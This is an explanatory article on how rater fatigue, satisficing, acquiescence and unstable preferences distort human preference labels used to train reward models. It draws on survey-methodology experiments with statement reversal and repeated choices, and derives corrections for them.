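# Telling Genuine Agreement from Fatigue and Acquiescence in Human Preference Data

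## What preference labels are and how they can mislead

A preference label records which of two answers a person judged better, or what score a person gave an answer. Developers of language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, collect large numbers of these labels. They use them to train models to give answers people like, and to compare models. The people who judge the answers are called raters, or "annotators" in many papers, and for the best-known models they are mostly paid workers.

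Developers usually treat a label as a preference, but raters also produce labels when they have stopped reading carefully or are going along with whichever answer sounds more confident. The stored record shows only which answer the rater chose, so these labels look the same as ones that reflect a real preference. Survey researchers have studied a version of this problem for about sixty years, because people also fill in questionnaires when they are tired or have no opinion.

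### How raters produce a label

In the basic task, a rater reads a prompt and two answers, then picks one. In *Lecture 8* of a 2026 course on training language models, Lambert asks students to compare two poems about an optimistic goldfish, each by a different model. One rhymes fairly regularly and the other is looser. Such a comparison has no answer key, so a developer who wants to know which poem is better has to ask people.

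The rating task varies. Anthropic's early research interface gave raters an eight-point scale, from A much better to B much better, with no midpoint, so every rater had to favor one answer. An early version of Arena, a public site where visitors compare models, allowed ties. Some chatbots ask only for a thumbs-up or thumbs-down on a single answer. Image generators show several pictures and record which one the user selects. Lambert explains in the textbook chapter *Preference Data* that developers commonly reduce graded comparisons to a pair before training, with one answer marked "chosen" and the other "rejected".

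That step discards information about how strong each preference was. The eight-point scale has no option for a tie, so a rater who thought A was far better and a rater who would have called it a tie can both be recorded as preferring A. "Chosen" also means only that an answer was judged better than the other one on the screen, so both answers may be wrong, or both excellent.

### From labels to a reward model

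Developers mainly use these pairs for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). They first train a separate reward model to score any answer, so that the scores predict which of two answers raters will choose. They then train the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly, so a person doesn't have to judge every answer the language model produces.

The link between choices and scores is a formula that the statisticians Bradley and Terry published in 1952. If s(A) and s(B) are the scores of two answers to the same prompt, then

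P(A chosen over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(s(A) − s(B))))

The right-hand side is the logistic function of the difference in scores. If the reward model gives A a score of 2 and B a score of 1, the difference is 1 and the predicted chance that a rater chooses A is 0.73. With equal scores the chance is 0.5, and with A ahead by 3 it is 0.95. Only the difference matters, so scores of 12 and 11 give the same prediction as 2 and 1.

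Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. If the rater chose A, which already had a probability of 0.73, the gap between the scores widens a little, but if the rater chose B, which had a probability of 0.27, the gap shrinks by more. If 73 of 100 raters chose A, the best-fitting gap would be the natural logarithm of 73/27, or about 1.

Those 73 choices could have arisen in different ways. Perhaps all 100 raters read both answers and found A slightly better, so that each had a 73% chance of choosing it. Or perhaps 46 raters saw clearly that A was better, and the other 54 clicked at random and split evenly, 27 to each side. The fitted gap is the same in both cases. It would also be the same if the 46 had picked A because it was longer, without reading either answer. Developers seldom collect 100 labels for one pair, so the reward model has to learn from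 many similar pairs together. If raters have a consistent habit, such as favoring longer answers, it can become part of the score.

### What this use of labels assumes

According to Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) in *Position*, the procedure assumes that each rater has a preference about the answers, that the task captures that preference, and that pooling labels recovers the true signal where raters disagree. The third assumption means that the remaining errors cancel.

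Critics have mostly attacked the idea that pooling works, arguing that disagreement often reflects real differences in values. Ghafouri and colleagues think developers should find out whether the labels record preferences at all before worrying about how to combine them. They accept that the assumptions are reasonable for many tasks, especially when one answer is plainly better and raters share an understanding of what they are judging. They have doubts about questions such as whether an answer is harmful, appropriate or politically neutral.

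This rests on an older assumption that a single number can represent what a person wants. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed in 1947 that it can if the person's preferences meet certain conditions. For instance, the person must be able to rank any two options, and if they prefer A to B and B to C, they must also prefer A to C. Lambert argues that essentially none of the conditions hold in RLHF, because preferences drift during labelling and depend on how the comparison is framed. That seems too strong for easy comparisons, but it is a fair warning about hard ones.

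Eckman, Plank and Kreuter (2024), in *Position*, argue for borrowing from survey methodology, the study of how to collect data by asking people questions. A labelling task looks much like a web survey, since a person sees a question and clicks one of a fixed set of choices. But a survey usually asks many different questions about the respondent and ends when they run out, while a rater judges similar items repeatedly, often for as long as they like. The goals also differ, because a pollster wants to estimate a share of the population and a developer wants patterns that predict labels for items nobody has judged. Both still need answers that reflect what people actually think, from a suitable range of people.

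The analogy has some experimental support. *Human-Centered Data Collection for Machine Learning* (Eckman, Gordon and Kreuter, 2026) describes a 2023 study in which Kern and colleagues randomly assigned raters to five versions of a screen for marking tweets as hate speech or offensive language. Raters who answered the two questions on separate screens applied both labels more often than raters who answered them together, and models trained on the separate-screen labels performed better on several measures. Across the five versions, the share of labels marking a tweet as offensive ranged from 52% to 59%. This seven-point difference suggests that labels depend partly on screen design, not only on opinions the raters already had.

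### How people answer, and how they cut corners

Tourangeau and Rasinski (1988), in *Cognitive Processes Underlying Context Effects in Attitude Measurement*, described answering an attitude question as a four-stage process. Survey researchers now commonly call the stages comprehension, retrieval, judgement and response. A rater comparing two answers to a question about a tenant's rights first reads the prompt and both answers and works out what "better" is supposed to mean (comprehension). The rater then recalls what they know about renting and about useful advice (retrieval), weighs all this up (judgement), and clicks a point on the scale to record the result (response).

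Answering a question carefully takes effort, and a labelling session demands that effort repeatedly. In *Response strategies for coping with the cognitive demands of attitude measures* (1991), the psychologist Jon Krosnick proposed that when a good answer would take a lot of work, some people satisfice, meaning they give an answer that is just good enough. His *Survey Research* (1999) distinguishes weak from strong satisficing. Weak satisficers still interpret the question, retrieve relevant information, form a judgement and choose a response, but less thoroughly. Strong satisficers skip retrieval and judgement. They look to the question's wording for an answer that would be easy to defend, and pick arbitrarily if the wording offers no hint. Typical shortcuts are taking the first acceptable option, agreeing with whatever the question asserts, and choosing the middle of the scale.

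Krosnick names three causes:

- **Task difficulty.** The question is hard to interpret, the relevant information is hard to recall, or something distracts the person.
- **Low ability.** The person has little practice in thinking about the topic, or in complex reasoning generally, and has no ready-made judgement to fall back on.
- **Low motivation.** The topic matters little to the person, or they doubt that their answers will have any useful effect, or they are tired.

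The best evidence for the theory in Krosnick's review concerns the order of the options. When people read unordered options themselves, every order effect that studies found favoured the options near the top. When an interviewer reads the options aloud, nearly all the effects favour the last ones, which are freshest in memory. Both patterns fit people who stop at the first answer they can justify. The effects are also generally stronger among people with weaker cognitive skills. However, Krosnick and Schuman found in 1988 that order effects were no larger among people who cared less about the topic or felt less sure of their opinions, which fits the theory badly. This evidence therefore supports the roles of ability and difficulty more firmly than the role of motivation.

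Acquiescence is the tendency to answer "yes", "true" or "agree" whatever the statement says. Krosnick counts it among the shortcuts, since agreeing saves the work of evaluating the claim. It is more of a danger in yes-or-no tasks, such as judging whether an answer is helpful or whether a suggested label is correct, than in a plain choice between A and B, which contains no statement to agree with.

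Fatigue is a change in a rater's labels caused by the length or burden of the work rather than the items. It is one cause of satisficing, because tired people are less willing to make an effort. A drift in labels over a session does not by itself prove fatigue, because raters also gain experience, and a very hateful post can make the next one look mild.

Deference means accepting, without checking, the judgement implied by a confident answer, a suggested label or the interface. Often this is strong satisficing, where the suggestion is the hint that makes an answer easy to defend. But deference isn't always laziness, since a rater who has found the last fifty suggestions correct has some reason to trust the next one. Eckman and colleagues list incentives, belief in authority and mental shortcuts as possible explanations, and note that labelling research had not drawn on social science to find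 out what makes the effect weaker or stronger.

### Answers without a settled preference

A non-attitude is a response from someone who has no opinion on the matter, whereas a satisficing rater might have reached a real view with more effort. The idea comes from Philip Converse's 1964 study of American public opinion, which found that people's answers to the same political question on different occasions were only weakly related. Converse concluded that many respondents had no stable attitude for the survey to measure. The term came later, in a 1970 essay, according to the biographical article *Philip Converse*.

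*Nonattitudes and American Public Opinion* reexamined survey data from 1956, 1958 and 1960 and rejected the thesis that only 20% to 30% of Americans held true attitudes on policy. It argued that a person can have an attitude and still express it somewhat differently from one interview to the next. Zaller and Feldman (1992) offered another explanation for the changing answers: people hold conflicting views on most issues and answer from whatever ideas come to mind at the time. The same dispute applies to preference labels, because a rater who chose A on Monday and B on Friday may have no opinion, a weak one, or conflicting considerations.

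Giving raters an explicit "don't know" button may not reveal whether they have a view. In one labelling experiment that Eckman, Plank and Kreuter report, fewer than 3% of the raters who had such a button used it, and the overall distribution of labels did not change. Nearly all of them may have had a view, or those with no view may have found it just as easy to click something else, as the theory of satisficing would allow.

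A constructed preference is one that a person forms when asked, from whatever considerations come to mind. Slovic's *The Construction of Preference* reviews the research behind this idea, including an experiment on the floor of a Las Vegas casino. Players saw two bets, each worth 9 chips on average. The safer bet gave an 11 in 12 chance of winning 12 chips and a 1 in 12 chance of losing 24. The riskier bet gave a 2 in 12 chance of winning 79 chips and a 10 in 12 chance of losing 5. Players split about evenly when choosing between them. But when players were later asked for the lowest price at which they would sell each bet, 87% of those who had chosen the safer bet put a higher price on the riskier one.

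So the order of preference depended on whether the experimenters asked for a choice or a price. Economists who doubted the result ran their own versions with better incentives and tighter controls, and the reversals persisted. They disappeared only in markets with repetition, feedback and harsh penalties for inconsistency. Slovic's explanation is that each way of asking draws attention to different features, so naming a price makes people think about the amounts of money. Choosing an answer and scoring one are a close parallel in preference data. Some datasets turn scores into pairs by treating the higher-rated answer as "chosen". This assumes that raters would have made the same choice if asked directly, but the casino players' choices did not match the order of their prices.

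A constructed preference still carries some information. If a rater picks A in three out of four contexts, Ghafouri and colleagues would call that a weak preference and train on it. A non-attitude gives a developer no information about what the rater values, even if the rater repeats the task many times.

### What "genuine" can mean in a test

Researchers cannot observe a preference directly, so they look for behaviour that a real preference should produce. A rater's answer should stay the same when researchers repeat or reword the question, or swap the positions of the two options. The answer should also depend on the content, so if one option becomes worse in a way that matters, the rater should become less likely to choose it.

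Each check detects something the others miss. A rater who always clicks the left-hand answer will look perfectly consistent when shown the same screen twice, and only swapping the answers reveals the habit. A rater who always picks the longer answer will pass both of those checks and can be detected only when researchers vary quality and length separately. All of these checks miss some problems, such as raters interpreting the criteria differently. One rater may take "helpful" to mean informative and another emotionally supportive, and both may apply their interpretation consistently. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend interviewing raters about how they understand the criteria, or testing statistically whether different groups interpret the same item differently.

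Failing a repeat test on a single pair is weak evidence that a rater has no preference, because raters with a mild preference often fail too. If the two occasions are independent, the earlier rater with a 73% chance of choosing A has a 0.73² + 0.27², or about 61%, chance of giving the same answer twice, compared with 50% for someone flipping a coin. Telling a mild preference from none therefore takes many pairs or many repeats, and the test is most informative on comparisons where one answer ought to win easily.

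Developers more often check agreement between raters, because it doesn't require anyone to label the same pair twice. The usual measure, kappa, takes the observed rate of agreement, subtracts the rate expected by chance, and divides by the largest value that difference could have. It is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. But two raters who always choose the longer answer will agree on every pair and get a kappa of 1 without reading the answers. Raters can also miss the same problem. Eckman and colleagues give the example of a mostly straight group of raters marking anti-gay tweets as safe. Low agreement does not show that the labels are bad either, since two people can hold firm and opposite views about a poem.

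The effect of a shared bias on a reward model depends on whether the errors lean one way. Symmetric error flips choices equally often in both directions, which shrinks the gap between two answers' scores. The better answer still scores higher if there are enough labels and fewer than half the choices are flipped. Directional error favours one kind of answer, such as the longer or more confident one, and collecting more labels does not remove it.

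## Testing for acquiescence by reversing survey statements

A person who answers "true" to a survey statement may believe it, or may be agreeing out of habit. Researchers can estimate how much habit contributes by showing the opposite statement to a similar group of people. Someone who answers "true" to "Pope Francis endorsed Donald Trump" because they believe it should answer "false" to "Pope Francis DID NOT endorse Donald Trump", while someone who agrees with everything will answer "true" to both.

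Hill and Roberts (2022), in *Acquiescence Bias Inflates Estimates of Conspiratorial Beliefs and Political Misperceptions*, ran this test on 53 questions. Their six surveys reached about 8,000 people in the United States and China between 2016 and 2021. They were worried about research on conspiracy theories because people who believe a claim and people who habitually agree give the same answer to an agree/disagree, yes/no or true/false question. Of the 28 articles they reviewed that asked people about a false or conspiratorial claim, 27 used one of these formats.

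### 53 statements and their opposites

Some statements came from earlier studies of rumours, such as the claim that aircraft vapour trails are secret chemical sprays. Others concerned political facts or economic figures. Each person saw either the original or the opposite version of each statement, chosen at random each time, so everyone saw a mixture. For many questions, people chose an answer such as "true", "false" or "not sure". For others, they rated how likely the statement was to be true, from 0 to 100, and earned more for accurate answers.

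To compare the two versions, Hill and Roberts counted people as endorsing the original claim if they answered "true" to the original or "false" to its opposite. They counted "not sure" and "don't know" as not endorsing it, whichever version the person saw. Without acquiescence, both versions should give the same rate of endorsement, apart from chance. Acquiescence raises the rate under the original wording and lowers it under the opposite one.

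The gap was sometimes large. On 28 October 2016, shortly before the presidential election, the director of the FBI told Congress that the bureau had found new emails relevant to its investigation of Hillary Clinton's private server. Four years later, 64% of Americans who saw a statement saying this said it was true. Among those who instead saw a statement that the director had kept the discovery to himself and not told Congress, only 22% said it was false. A researcher who used only one of these statements would therefore estimate that either 64% or 22% of Americans knew about the announcement, depending on the statement.

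Of the 53 questions, 52 had a gap in this direction. The gap was small for the claim that the Chinese government created the coronavirus as a weapon. It reached 43 points in China for the claim that Barack Obama was not born in the United States, and 46 points in one American survey for a question about cuts to food stamps. Gaps also appeared when people gave probabilities and when accurate answers earned them money, so neither a finer scale nor a reward eliminates the gap.

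Part of a gap can come from paired statements that aren't exact opposites. The FBI pair has this weakness because "kept to himself" adds something to a plain denial. Hill and Roberts therefore repeated the comparison with the 35 questions whose two versions were unambiguous opposites, differing by little more than the word "not". All 35 had the expected gap, and on average it was slightly larger than for the looser pairs. One of the 35 also concerned the FBI and Clinton's emails. In that pair, 44% endorsed the claim that the new emails had changed the director's view that Clinton should face no charges, compared with 11% under the opposite wording.

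Only one question had a reversed gap, of 12.5 points, and its two statements were not exact opposites. The original claimed that American officials had planned the attacks of 11 September 2001, and the reversed version claimed that officials had tried to prevent them. A person can reject both, but rejecting the second counted as endorsing the conspiracy theory.

### Deriving the correction, and where it can fail

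Let b be the share of people who would endorse the claim if nobody acquiesced. Suppose that acquiescence raises endorsement of the original by d and lowers it by the same amount under the opposite wording. Then:

endorsement under the original wording = b + d

endorsement under the opposite wording = b − d

b is half the sum of the two lines, and d is half their difference. For the FBI announcement, b is (64 + 22) / 2, or 43%, and d is (64 − 22) / 2, or 21 points. For the cleaner question about charges, b is 27.5% and d is 16.5 points. If more people saw one version than the other, the researcher should average the two rates rather than pool all the answers, because pooling would give the more common wording too much weight.

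The 43% estimate depends on how the researcher counts people who are unsure. On questions like this one, about 45% of respondents with a high school education or less chose "not sure", and 32% of those with a postgraduate degree did. Suppose 30% chose it for the FBI announcement under both wordings. Counting each of them as half an endorsement would add 15 points to both rates and raise the estimate of b to 58%, but d would still be 21 points, so the method measures the bias more reliably than it measures the belief.

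It also assumes that acquiescence shifts the two versions by equal amounts. Hill and Roberts call this assumption untested, and it cannot be tested with only two wordings. If acquiescence adds u points to one version and takes v points off the other, we can calculate only the total, u + v, from the data. In the FBI example the total is 42. The true figure is 43% if the shifts are equal, but it could be as low as 22% if all the distortion is in the original version, or as high as 64% if it is all in the opposite version.

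A simple model can help show when the midpoint is inaccurate. Suppose some respondents answer "true" to anything and the rest answer honestly. The gap in endorsement between the two versions would then equal the share of automatic agreers, which is 42% in the FBI example. The 22% who endorsed the claim under the opposite wording would all come from the other 58% of the sample, so the rate of agreement among honest respondents would be 22/58, or 38%. The midpoint correction gives 43%, which is reasonably close.

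The correction is much less accurate for rare beliefs. If 20% of people agree with anything and 2% of the rest believe a rumour, the original wording gives an estimated belief rate of 21.6% and the opposite wording gives 1.6%. The corrected estimate is 11.6%, almost six times the 2% rate among people who don't agree automatically, because it counts everyone who does as half a believer. Belief in conspiracy theories is often rare, so this error matters for the research the correction is meant to repair. Hill and Roberts sensibly advise publishing the results for both wordings alongside any corrected figure.

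They also compared corrected estimates for three rumours with answers to multiple-choice questions, which offer no obvious way to simply agree. Multiple choice gave a lower estimate for the rumour that Obama's health care law created "death panels", but a higher one for the rumour that Obama was born abroad. Individuals also answered inconsistently. About 20% of those who had endorsed the death panel rumour in true/false form later chose the multiple-choice option that the law had nationalised healthcare. Since nobody knows the true rates, the comparison can't show which method is better.

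### A coding error and a second panel

Acquiescence does more damage when some groups are more prone to it than others, because it can then make their beliefs appear to differ when they don't. *Acquiescence Bias and Criterion Validity* (2026) reports 160 tests in which acquiescence sometimes severely distorted the relationship between two attitudes and sometimes reversed its direction. The classic example of a group difference is education. Survey researchers have warned since 1960 that people with less schooling acquiesce more, and Hill and Roberts originally found the same.

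That finding was a mistake. The survey company had recorded the education of 14 respondents as −3105, a code for "none of the above", on a scale with eight categories. The analysis treated the code as a real level of education, thousands of steps below the lowest category, so 14 people out of 2,055 largely determined the result. In January 2025, Hill and Roberts (2025) published a correction to *Acquiescence Bias Inflates Estimates of Conspiratorial Beliefs and Political Misperceptions*. Without the false values, acquiescence increased with education, which contradicted decades of research. The error did not affect the paper's main findings or its method for correcting the bias.

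The three political scientists who found the error then investigated the new result. In *Survey Quality and Acquiescence Bias*, Cruz, Bouyamourn and Ornstein (2026) repeated the experiment in August 2025 on two online panels, Lucid and Bovitz–Forthright. Lucid, which now belongs to Cint, had supplied the 2020 respondents. Bovitz–Forthright has a better record for answer quality. Respondents judged 12 of the original statements and eight new ones about the 2024 election campaign. The table gives the full gap between wordings, which is twice d, with "not sure" counted as half.

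| Survey | Respondents | Gap between wordings | Change in gap per step of education |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lucid, 2020 | 1,400 | 14.7 points | +2.2 points |
| Lucid/Cint, 2025 | 2,193 | 11.7 points | +1.2 points |
| Bovitz–Forthright, 2025 | 3,036 | 4.9 points | −0.3 points (not distinguishable from zero) |

For comparison, *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) cites Krosnick's 1999 estimate that acquiescence has an effect of around 10%. The new figures suggest that the effect varies too much for a single estimate, since the same statements in the same month gave a gap more than twice as large on one panel as on the other.

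Cruz and colleagues tested three explanations for the link with education. They suspected that some people on Lucid were claiming degrees they did not have and clicking through the questions. If so, the link should disappear on a panel with more honest respondents. It did disappear on such a panel, where the researchers could also check each person's stated education against the company's records.

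Another possibility was that educated people half-remembered the events of 2016 and deferred to the researchers on the details. If so, the link between education and acquiescence should be weaker for recent, famous claims. One new statement was that the city manager of Springfield, Ohio, had confirmed receiving credible reports of pets being eaten, a rumour that spread widely in 2024. The wording made no significant difference at any level of education on Bovitz, but on Lucid it made a difference of nearly 25 points, only among people who said they had a postgraduate degree. Scores on a short politics quiz were also unrelated to acquiescence, so deference by the well informed looks unlikely.

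The remaining explanation was that educated people dislike admitting uncertainty, so they guess "true" where others choose "not sure". The researchers gave the "not sure" option to a random subset of each sample. In the Bovitz sample, the wording effect was largest when the option was available, which would be unexpected if people guessed "true" because they had no way to express doubt. Education made no difference in that sample, with or without the option.

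Low-quality answers are therefore the best explanation of the three. It is hard to see why real postgraduates would acquiesce heavily on one website and not on another. However, the panels may differ in other ways, so the experiment does not prove that fraud caused the whole excess on Lucid.

### Why attention checks were not enough

One remedy is to drop inattentive respondents. Cruz and colleagues asked every respondent to read a short passage about a local policy dispute and answer three multiple-choice questions about it. On Lucid, 41% answered all three correctly, compared with 66% on Bovitz.

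Keeping only these people helped, but it did not make the panels equivalent. For someone with a typical level of education, the published regressions imply a gap of about 9 points among perfect scorers on Lucid and about 5 on Bovitz. The odd link with education also remained among Lucid's perfect scorers, though it was weaker and only marginally significant. In the original survey's 2020 sample, the gap was almost 15 points even though everyone had already passed an attention check.

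A person can read one passage carefully to stay eligible for payment and then click through twenty statements. Developers who screen raters with hidden checks face the same problem, so they still need to recruit from a good panel. Reversing some of the statements lets them compare panels directly on acquiescence bias.

### Forced choice and its own bias

Survey researchers often try to avoid acquiescence by removing the "agree" option. In the 2020 wave of the American National Election Studies, a long-running academic survey, respondents saw a claim next to its denial and said which was more likely to be true. Cruz and colleagues think this format is better than an agree/disagree question in most cases. The format closely resembles the standard preference task.

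Forced-choice questions can have an order bias instead. The 2020 survey always listed the two statements in the same order, so we can't tell how many people chose the first one because of its position. The survey varied the order of the options in a follow-up question about confidence. Among people who had said that most scientific evidence shows childhood vaccines cause autism, 10% called themselves "extremely" confident when that option came last and 15% when it came first. Hill and Roberts treat this as acquiescence, but a habit of choosing the first option explains it at least as well. Randomising the positions of A and B in preference data addresses this habit by making the errors it causes symmetric.

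A researcher can also use a single question that asks how helpful an answer is, from "not at all" to "extremely", instead of asking whether people agree that it is helpful. Saris and Krosnick (2005) compared the two formats in *Comparing Questions with Agree/Disagree Response Options to Questions with Construct-Specific Response Options*. However, *Much ado about acquiescence* (2015), a study of questions from the 2012 election survey, argued that there was little evidence that rewriting the options improves the data. Removing the word "agree" may eliminate acquiescence bias without making people think harder.

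Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025), in *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, directly compared two formats for preference labels. They had 33 raters, recruited through a graduate computer science course, judge 720 pairs of answers from a public Anthropic dataset. In one format raters scored each answer separately from 1 to 5, and in the other they chose A, B or neither. Each rater judged the same items in both formats, at different times and in a different order.

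Forced choice did not noticeably improve agreement between raters on which answer was better. Kappa was 0.40 for direct choices and 0.38 for choices inferred from scores. But a rater's scores implied the same result as their direct choice in only 60% of cases. They implied the opposite preference in 12%, and in the remaining 28%, one format recorded a preference and the other did not. Some of this mismatch may be ordinary inconsistency, which could not be measured because nobody repeated a task in the same format. The experiment also did not test for acquiescence specifically, because neither task had a reversed version.

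### Where acquiescence could enter preference data

Yes/no tasks are the most susceptible to acquiescence, but it may also affect scores. A 1-to-5 scoring task has no statement to agree with, but a rater who wants to be agreeable can still give higher scores.

A general tendency to approve would do limited harm to a reward model. If a rater adds half a point to every score, the difference between two answers stays the same, unless both reach the top of the scale and tie. The tendency does more harm when it varies between raters, because comparing approval rates for answers judged by different people could favor an answer whose raters were more agreeable.

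Acquiescence may also vary with the item. It was greater on average in China than in the United States, and Hill and Roberts suggest this is because many of the rumours were about American politics and unfamiliar to Chinese respondents. If raters likewise say "yes" more readily when they cannot judge an answer, a yes/no task will be biased towards answers that are hard to check. No experiment discussed here tests this in preference data, but technical and medical questions would be a good place to start.

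Reversing statements is harder to apply to thumbs-up buttons, because people can ignore them. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) describes a reward model for the Meta AI chatbot that learned from a voluntary "Love" reaction, with answers labeled 1 if they received it and 0 if they did not. A zero might mean that the user disliked the answer, was indifferent, or never thought of pressing the button. Users might also press it out of politeness, but researchers cannot test for that by reversing a statement when most users don't respond.

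The known problems with such buttons mostly concern when people press them. According to *CharacterFlywheel* (2026), an account of improving a chatbot already in public use, people often skipped the button after a clarifying question and pressed it after the final answer. They also tended to press it at the end of a conversation, where the chatbot's replies often contained flattery. A model trained on these signals favoured long answers over clarifying questions. The developers therefore used the signals only as one of several scores for ranking candidate answers, and did not train the chatbot to maximise them directly. The bias in these signals resembles acquiescence because people approve of pleasant replies, but it has a different cause.

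Direct measurements of acquiescence in preference labels are scarce. The closest design comes from Contreras (2026), *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, a study of whether language models behave as they describe themselves. In it, 151 human raters judged 300 chatbot responses against five statements about traits such as caution and wordiness, and the direction of each statement varied at random. This applies the reversal test to model outputs, although the study was designed to compare models, not to measure how often raters say "agree". Contreras has released the ratings, so other researchers could use them to measure acquiescence.

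Randomising the direction also protects a model's average caution score, because an agreeable rater pushes the score up under one wording and down under the other, so the errors tend to cancel. However, it lowers agreement between raters who saw opposite wordings of the same statement. Agreement on individual responses in this study was modest, perhaps partly because of acquiescence.

A developer could run the same test on a yes/no task by asking "Is this answer helpful?" for half the items and "Is this answer unhelpful?" for the other half. The wording should stay plain, because a "yes" to a question like "Isn't this answer unhelpful?" can be ambiguous. The test works much better for a whole panel than for one person. If a rater judges 20 items, ten with each wording, the measured gap has a standard error of up to 22 points, which would hide most of the effects reported above. With 400 items,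 the standard error falls to 5 points, which is enough to identify a strongly acquiescent rater but not a mildly acquiescent one.

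## Asking the same choice twice in survey experiments

The reversal test requires a statement that people can accept or reject, so it doesn't work for a plain choice between A and B. Researchers can instead ask for the same choice twice. People with a settled preference should pick the same option both times, and researchers can use the share who switch to estimate how many recorded choices are wrong.

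The most detailed evidence comes from conjoint surveys. In the usual version, a respondent chooses between two profiles, such as political candidates or housing developments. Both profiles list the same attributes, and researchers assign the values at random. Clayton, Horiuchi and colleagues (2026), in *Correcting Measurement Error Bias in Conjoint Survey Experiments*, used eight published studies of this kind to measure how often people contradict themselves. King (2025), one of the team, showed a typical question in a lecture with the same title. One candidate for Congress was a 52-year-old Republican with 12 years in office who wanted to give undocumented immigrants legal status. The other was a 60-year-old Democrat with 4 years in office who opposed legal status. The table comparing them had 13 rows, and the respondent had to vote for one candidate.

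Randomizing the attributes lets researchers work out which ones sway people. The usual measure is how much a profile's chance of winning changes when one attribute changes, averaged over all the other attributes. *Anytime-Valid Inference in Conjoint Experiments* (2026) defines it formally. If candidates with 12 years' experience won 55% of the time and candidates with 4 years won 48%, the effect of the extra experience would be 7 percentage points.

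A preference label has much the same form, since the rater must also pick one of two options with different strengths. Researchers analyse both kinds of choice with the same formula, the Bradley–Terry model, which *Eliciting Von Neumann-Morgenstern utility from discrete choices with response error* (2026) describes as the most widely used model for choices that contain errors. The main difference is that a conjoint table lists the attributes and varies them independently, whereas a rater has to find the differences between two chatbot answers by reading them. Raters might therefore be less consistent than survey respondents on subtle comparisons, and more consistent when one answer is plainly wrong.

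### Eight studies with a repeated question

Clayton and colleagues collected new data for all eight studies, which covered subjects such as immigration, climate agreements and housing. Each of 3,289 Americans took part in two of the studies, chosen at random. They made five choices per study and then a sixth, which repeated the first with the two profiles' positions on the screen swapped.

Same-rater consistency ranged from 73.0% to 80.7% across the studies and averaged 77%. Random choice would score 50%, so respondents were only about halfway from there to perfect consistency. *Who's to Blame for Survey Instability* (Jenke and King, 2026) found much the same in 53 surveys over three years, where 23.0% of people changed their answer on average.

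The original findings nevertheless held up well. Clayton and colleagues re-estimated 170 attribute effects, and within a typical study the old and new estimates correlated at 0.9. But a successful replication does not show that the choices were accurate, because random errors shrink the effects by a similar amount in both rounds.

The respondents came from Lucid, the panel on which Cruz and colleagues found heavy acquiescence, and other samples were more consistent. Volunteers recruited through Harvard gave the same answer 88% of the time in a simpler housing survey. A developer should therefore measure consistency on its own raters and tasks instead of assuming the 77% applies.

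Respondents were more consistent on ordinary survey questions than on choices between candidates. Clayton and colleagues asked 503 people to choose between candidates and to give their own views on the same subjects, such as whether the economy needs a strong government or a free market. About a week later they asked everything again. Consistency was 79.5% for the candidate choices and 86.7% to 97.4% for the three ordinary questions. Many people evidently had stable views on the separate issues but wavered when they had to trade one off against another. A rater who changes their mind about two answers may likewise have firm views on accuracy and clarity, but not on how much of one is worth giving up for the other.

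### How much inattention explains

Clayton and colleagues removed people who failed an attention check before the eight studies began, so the 77% comes only from respondents who passed. In an earlier survey that kept both groups, consistency over a week was 81% among attentive people and 69% among inattentive ones. Inattention matters, but about one in five attentive people still changed their answer.

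The breakdown for the eight studies themselves is unreliable. The appendix to Clayton and colleagues lists consistency of 72% overall, but 63% for people who said they never give joke answers to surveys and 56% for everyone else. The overall rate cannot be higher than both groups' rates.

Jenke and King reached a similar conclusion by timing respondents. Those who spent about two seconds on a choice were no more consistent than chance. The share who changed their answer fell quickly with more time, but levelled off at 22% after about ten seconds.

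### Deriving the correction

Let t be the chance that a recorded choice is the opposite of what the respondent prefers. The two recorded choices match if both are right, which has probability (1 − t)², or if both are flipped, which has probability t². So:

consistency = (1 − t)² + t² = 1 − 2t(1 − t)

Solving for t, and assuming that fewer than half of choices are flipped, gives:

t = (1 − √(2 × consistency − 1)) / 2

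If consistency is 75%, the square root is about 0.707 and t is about 14.6%. This is lower than the 25% of people who changed their answer, because each of them made only one wrong choice out of two, which accounts for 12.5% of all recorded choices. The other 2.1% come from people who gave the wrong answer both times and so looked consistent.

The flip rate can then correct an observed share. If q is the share of people who truly prefer A, the recorded share p consists of A's supporters whose choices were not flipped, plus B's supporters whose choices were:

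p = q(1 − t) + (1 − q)t

q = (p − t) / (1 − 2t)

If 60% of recorded choices favour A and t is 0.146, the corrected share is (0.60 − 0.146) / 0.707, or about 64%. In a group of 100 people where 64 prefer A, about nine of those 64 would be recorded as choosing B and about five of the other 36 as choosing A, which gives the original 60 recorded choices for A.

The correction always moves a share away from 50%, so it never changes which option is ahead. The result isn't very sensitive to the exact consistency. Across the range of consistency in the eight studies, an observed 60% becomes between 62.8% and 64.7%. The difference between two shares grows by the same factor as each share's distance from 50%, so at 75% consistency a 10-point effect becomes 14 points. The correction also increases sampling error, but in simulations by Clayton and colleagues the corrected estimates were closer to the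 truth overall in almost every case. The exceptions had heavy measurement error and a true share close to 50%.

The correction adds little for a developer who only wants to know which of two answers is better, but it matters more when comparing groups of raters. In one of the Clayton team's surveys, about news articles, people aged 18 to 24 were about 65% consistent and people over 55 about 87%. Suppose 70% of each group truly prefers A. The recorded shares would be 61% in the younger group and 67% in the older group, a six-point gap even though both groups hold the same views.

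Such gaps can make published results misleading. A well-known study of attitudes to immigration found that men and women differed by 4 points in how they judged immigrants who had previously entered the country without authorization. When Clayton and colleagues corrected each group separately, the difference fell to half a point and was no longer statistically significant.

Conjoint researchers can sometimes estimate consistency without repeating a question. They pair the tasks that each person answered, plot how often people chose the same side against the number of attributes that differ between the two tasks, and extend the line to zero differences. These estimates were close to the direct ones in all eight studies. Chatbot answers have no list of attributes to count, so a developer would normally need to repeat questions. Developers can also build an estimated flip rate into the training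 of a reward model instead of correcting the shares afterwards.

### Do people remember their first answer?

The formula for t assumes that errors on the two occasions are independent. If people remember their first choice and repeat it, consistency will be too high and the estimated flip rate too low.

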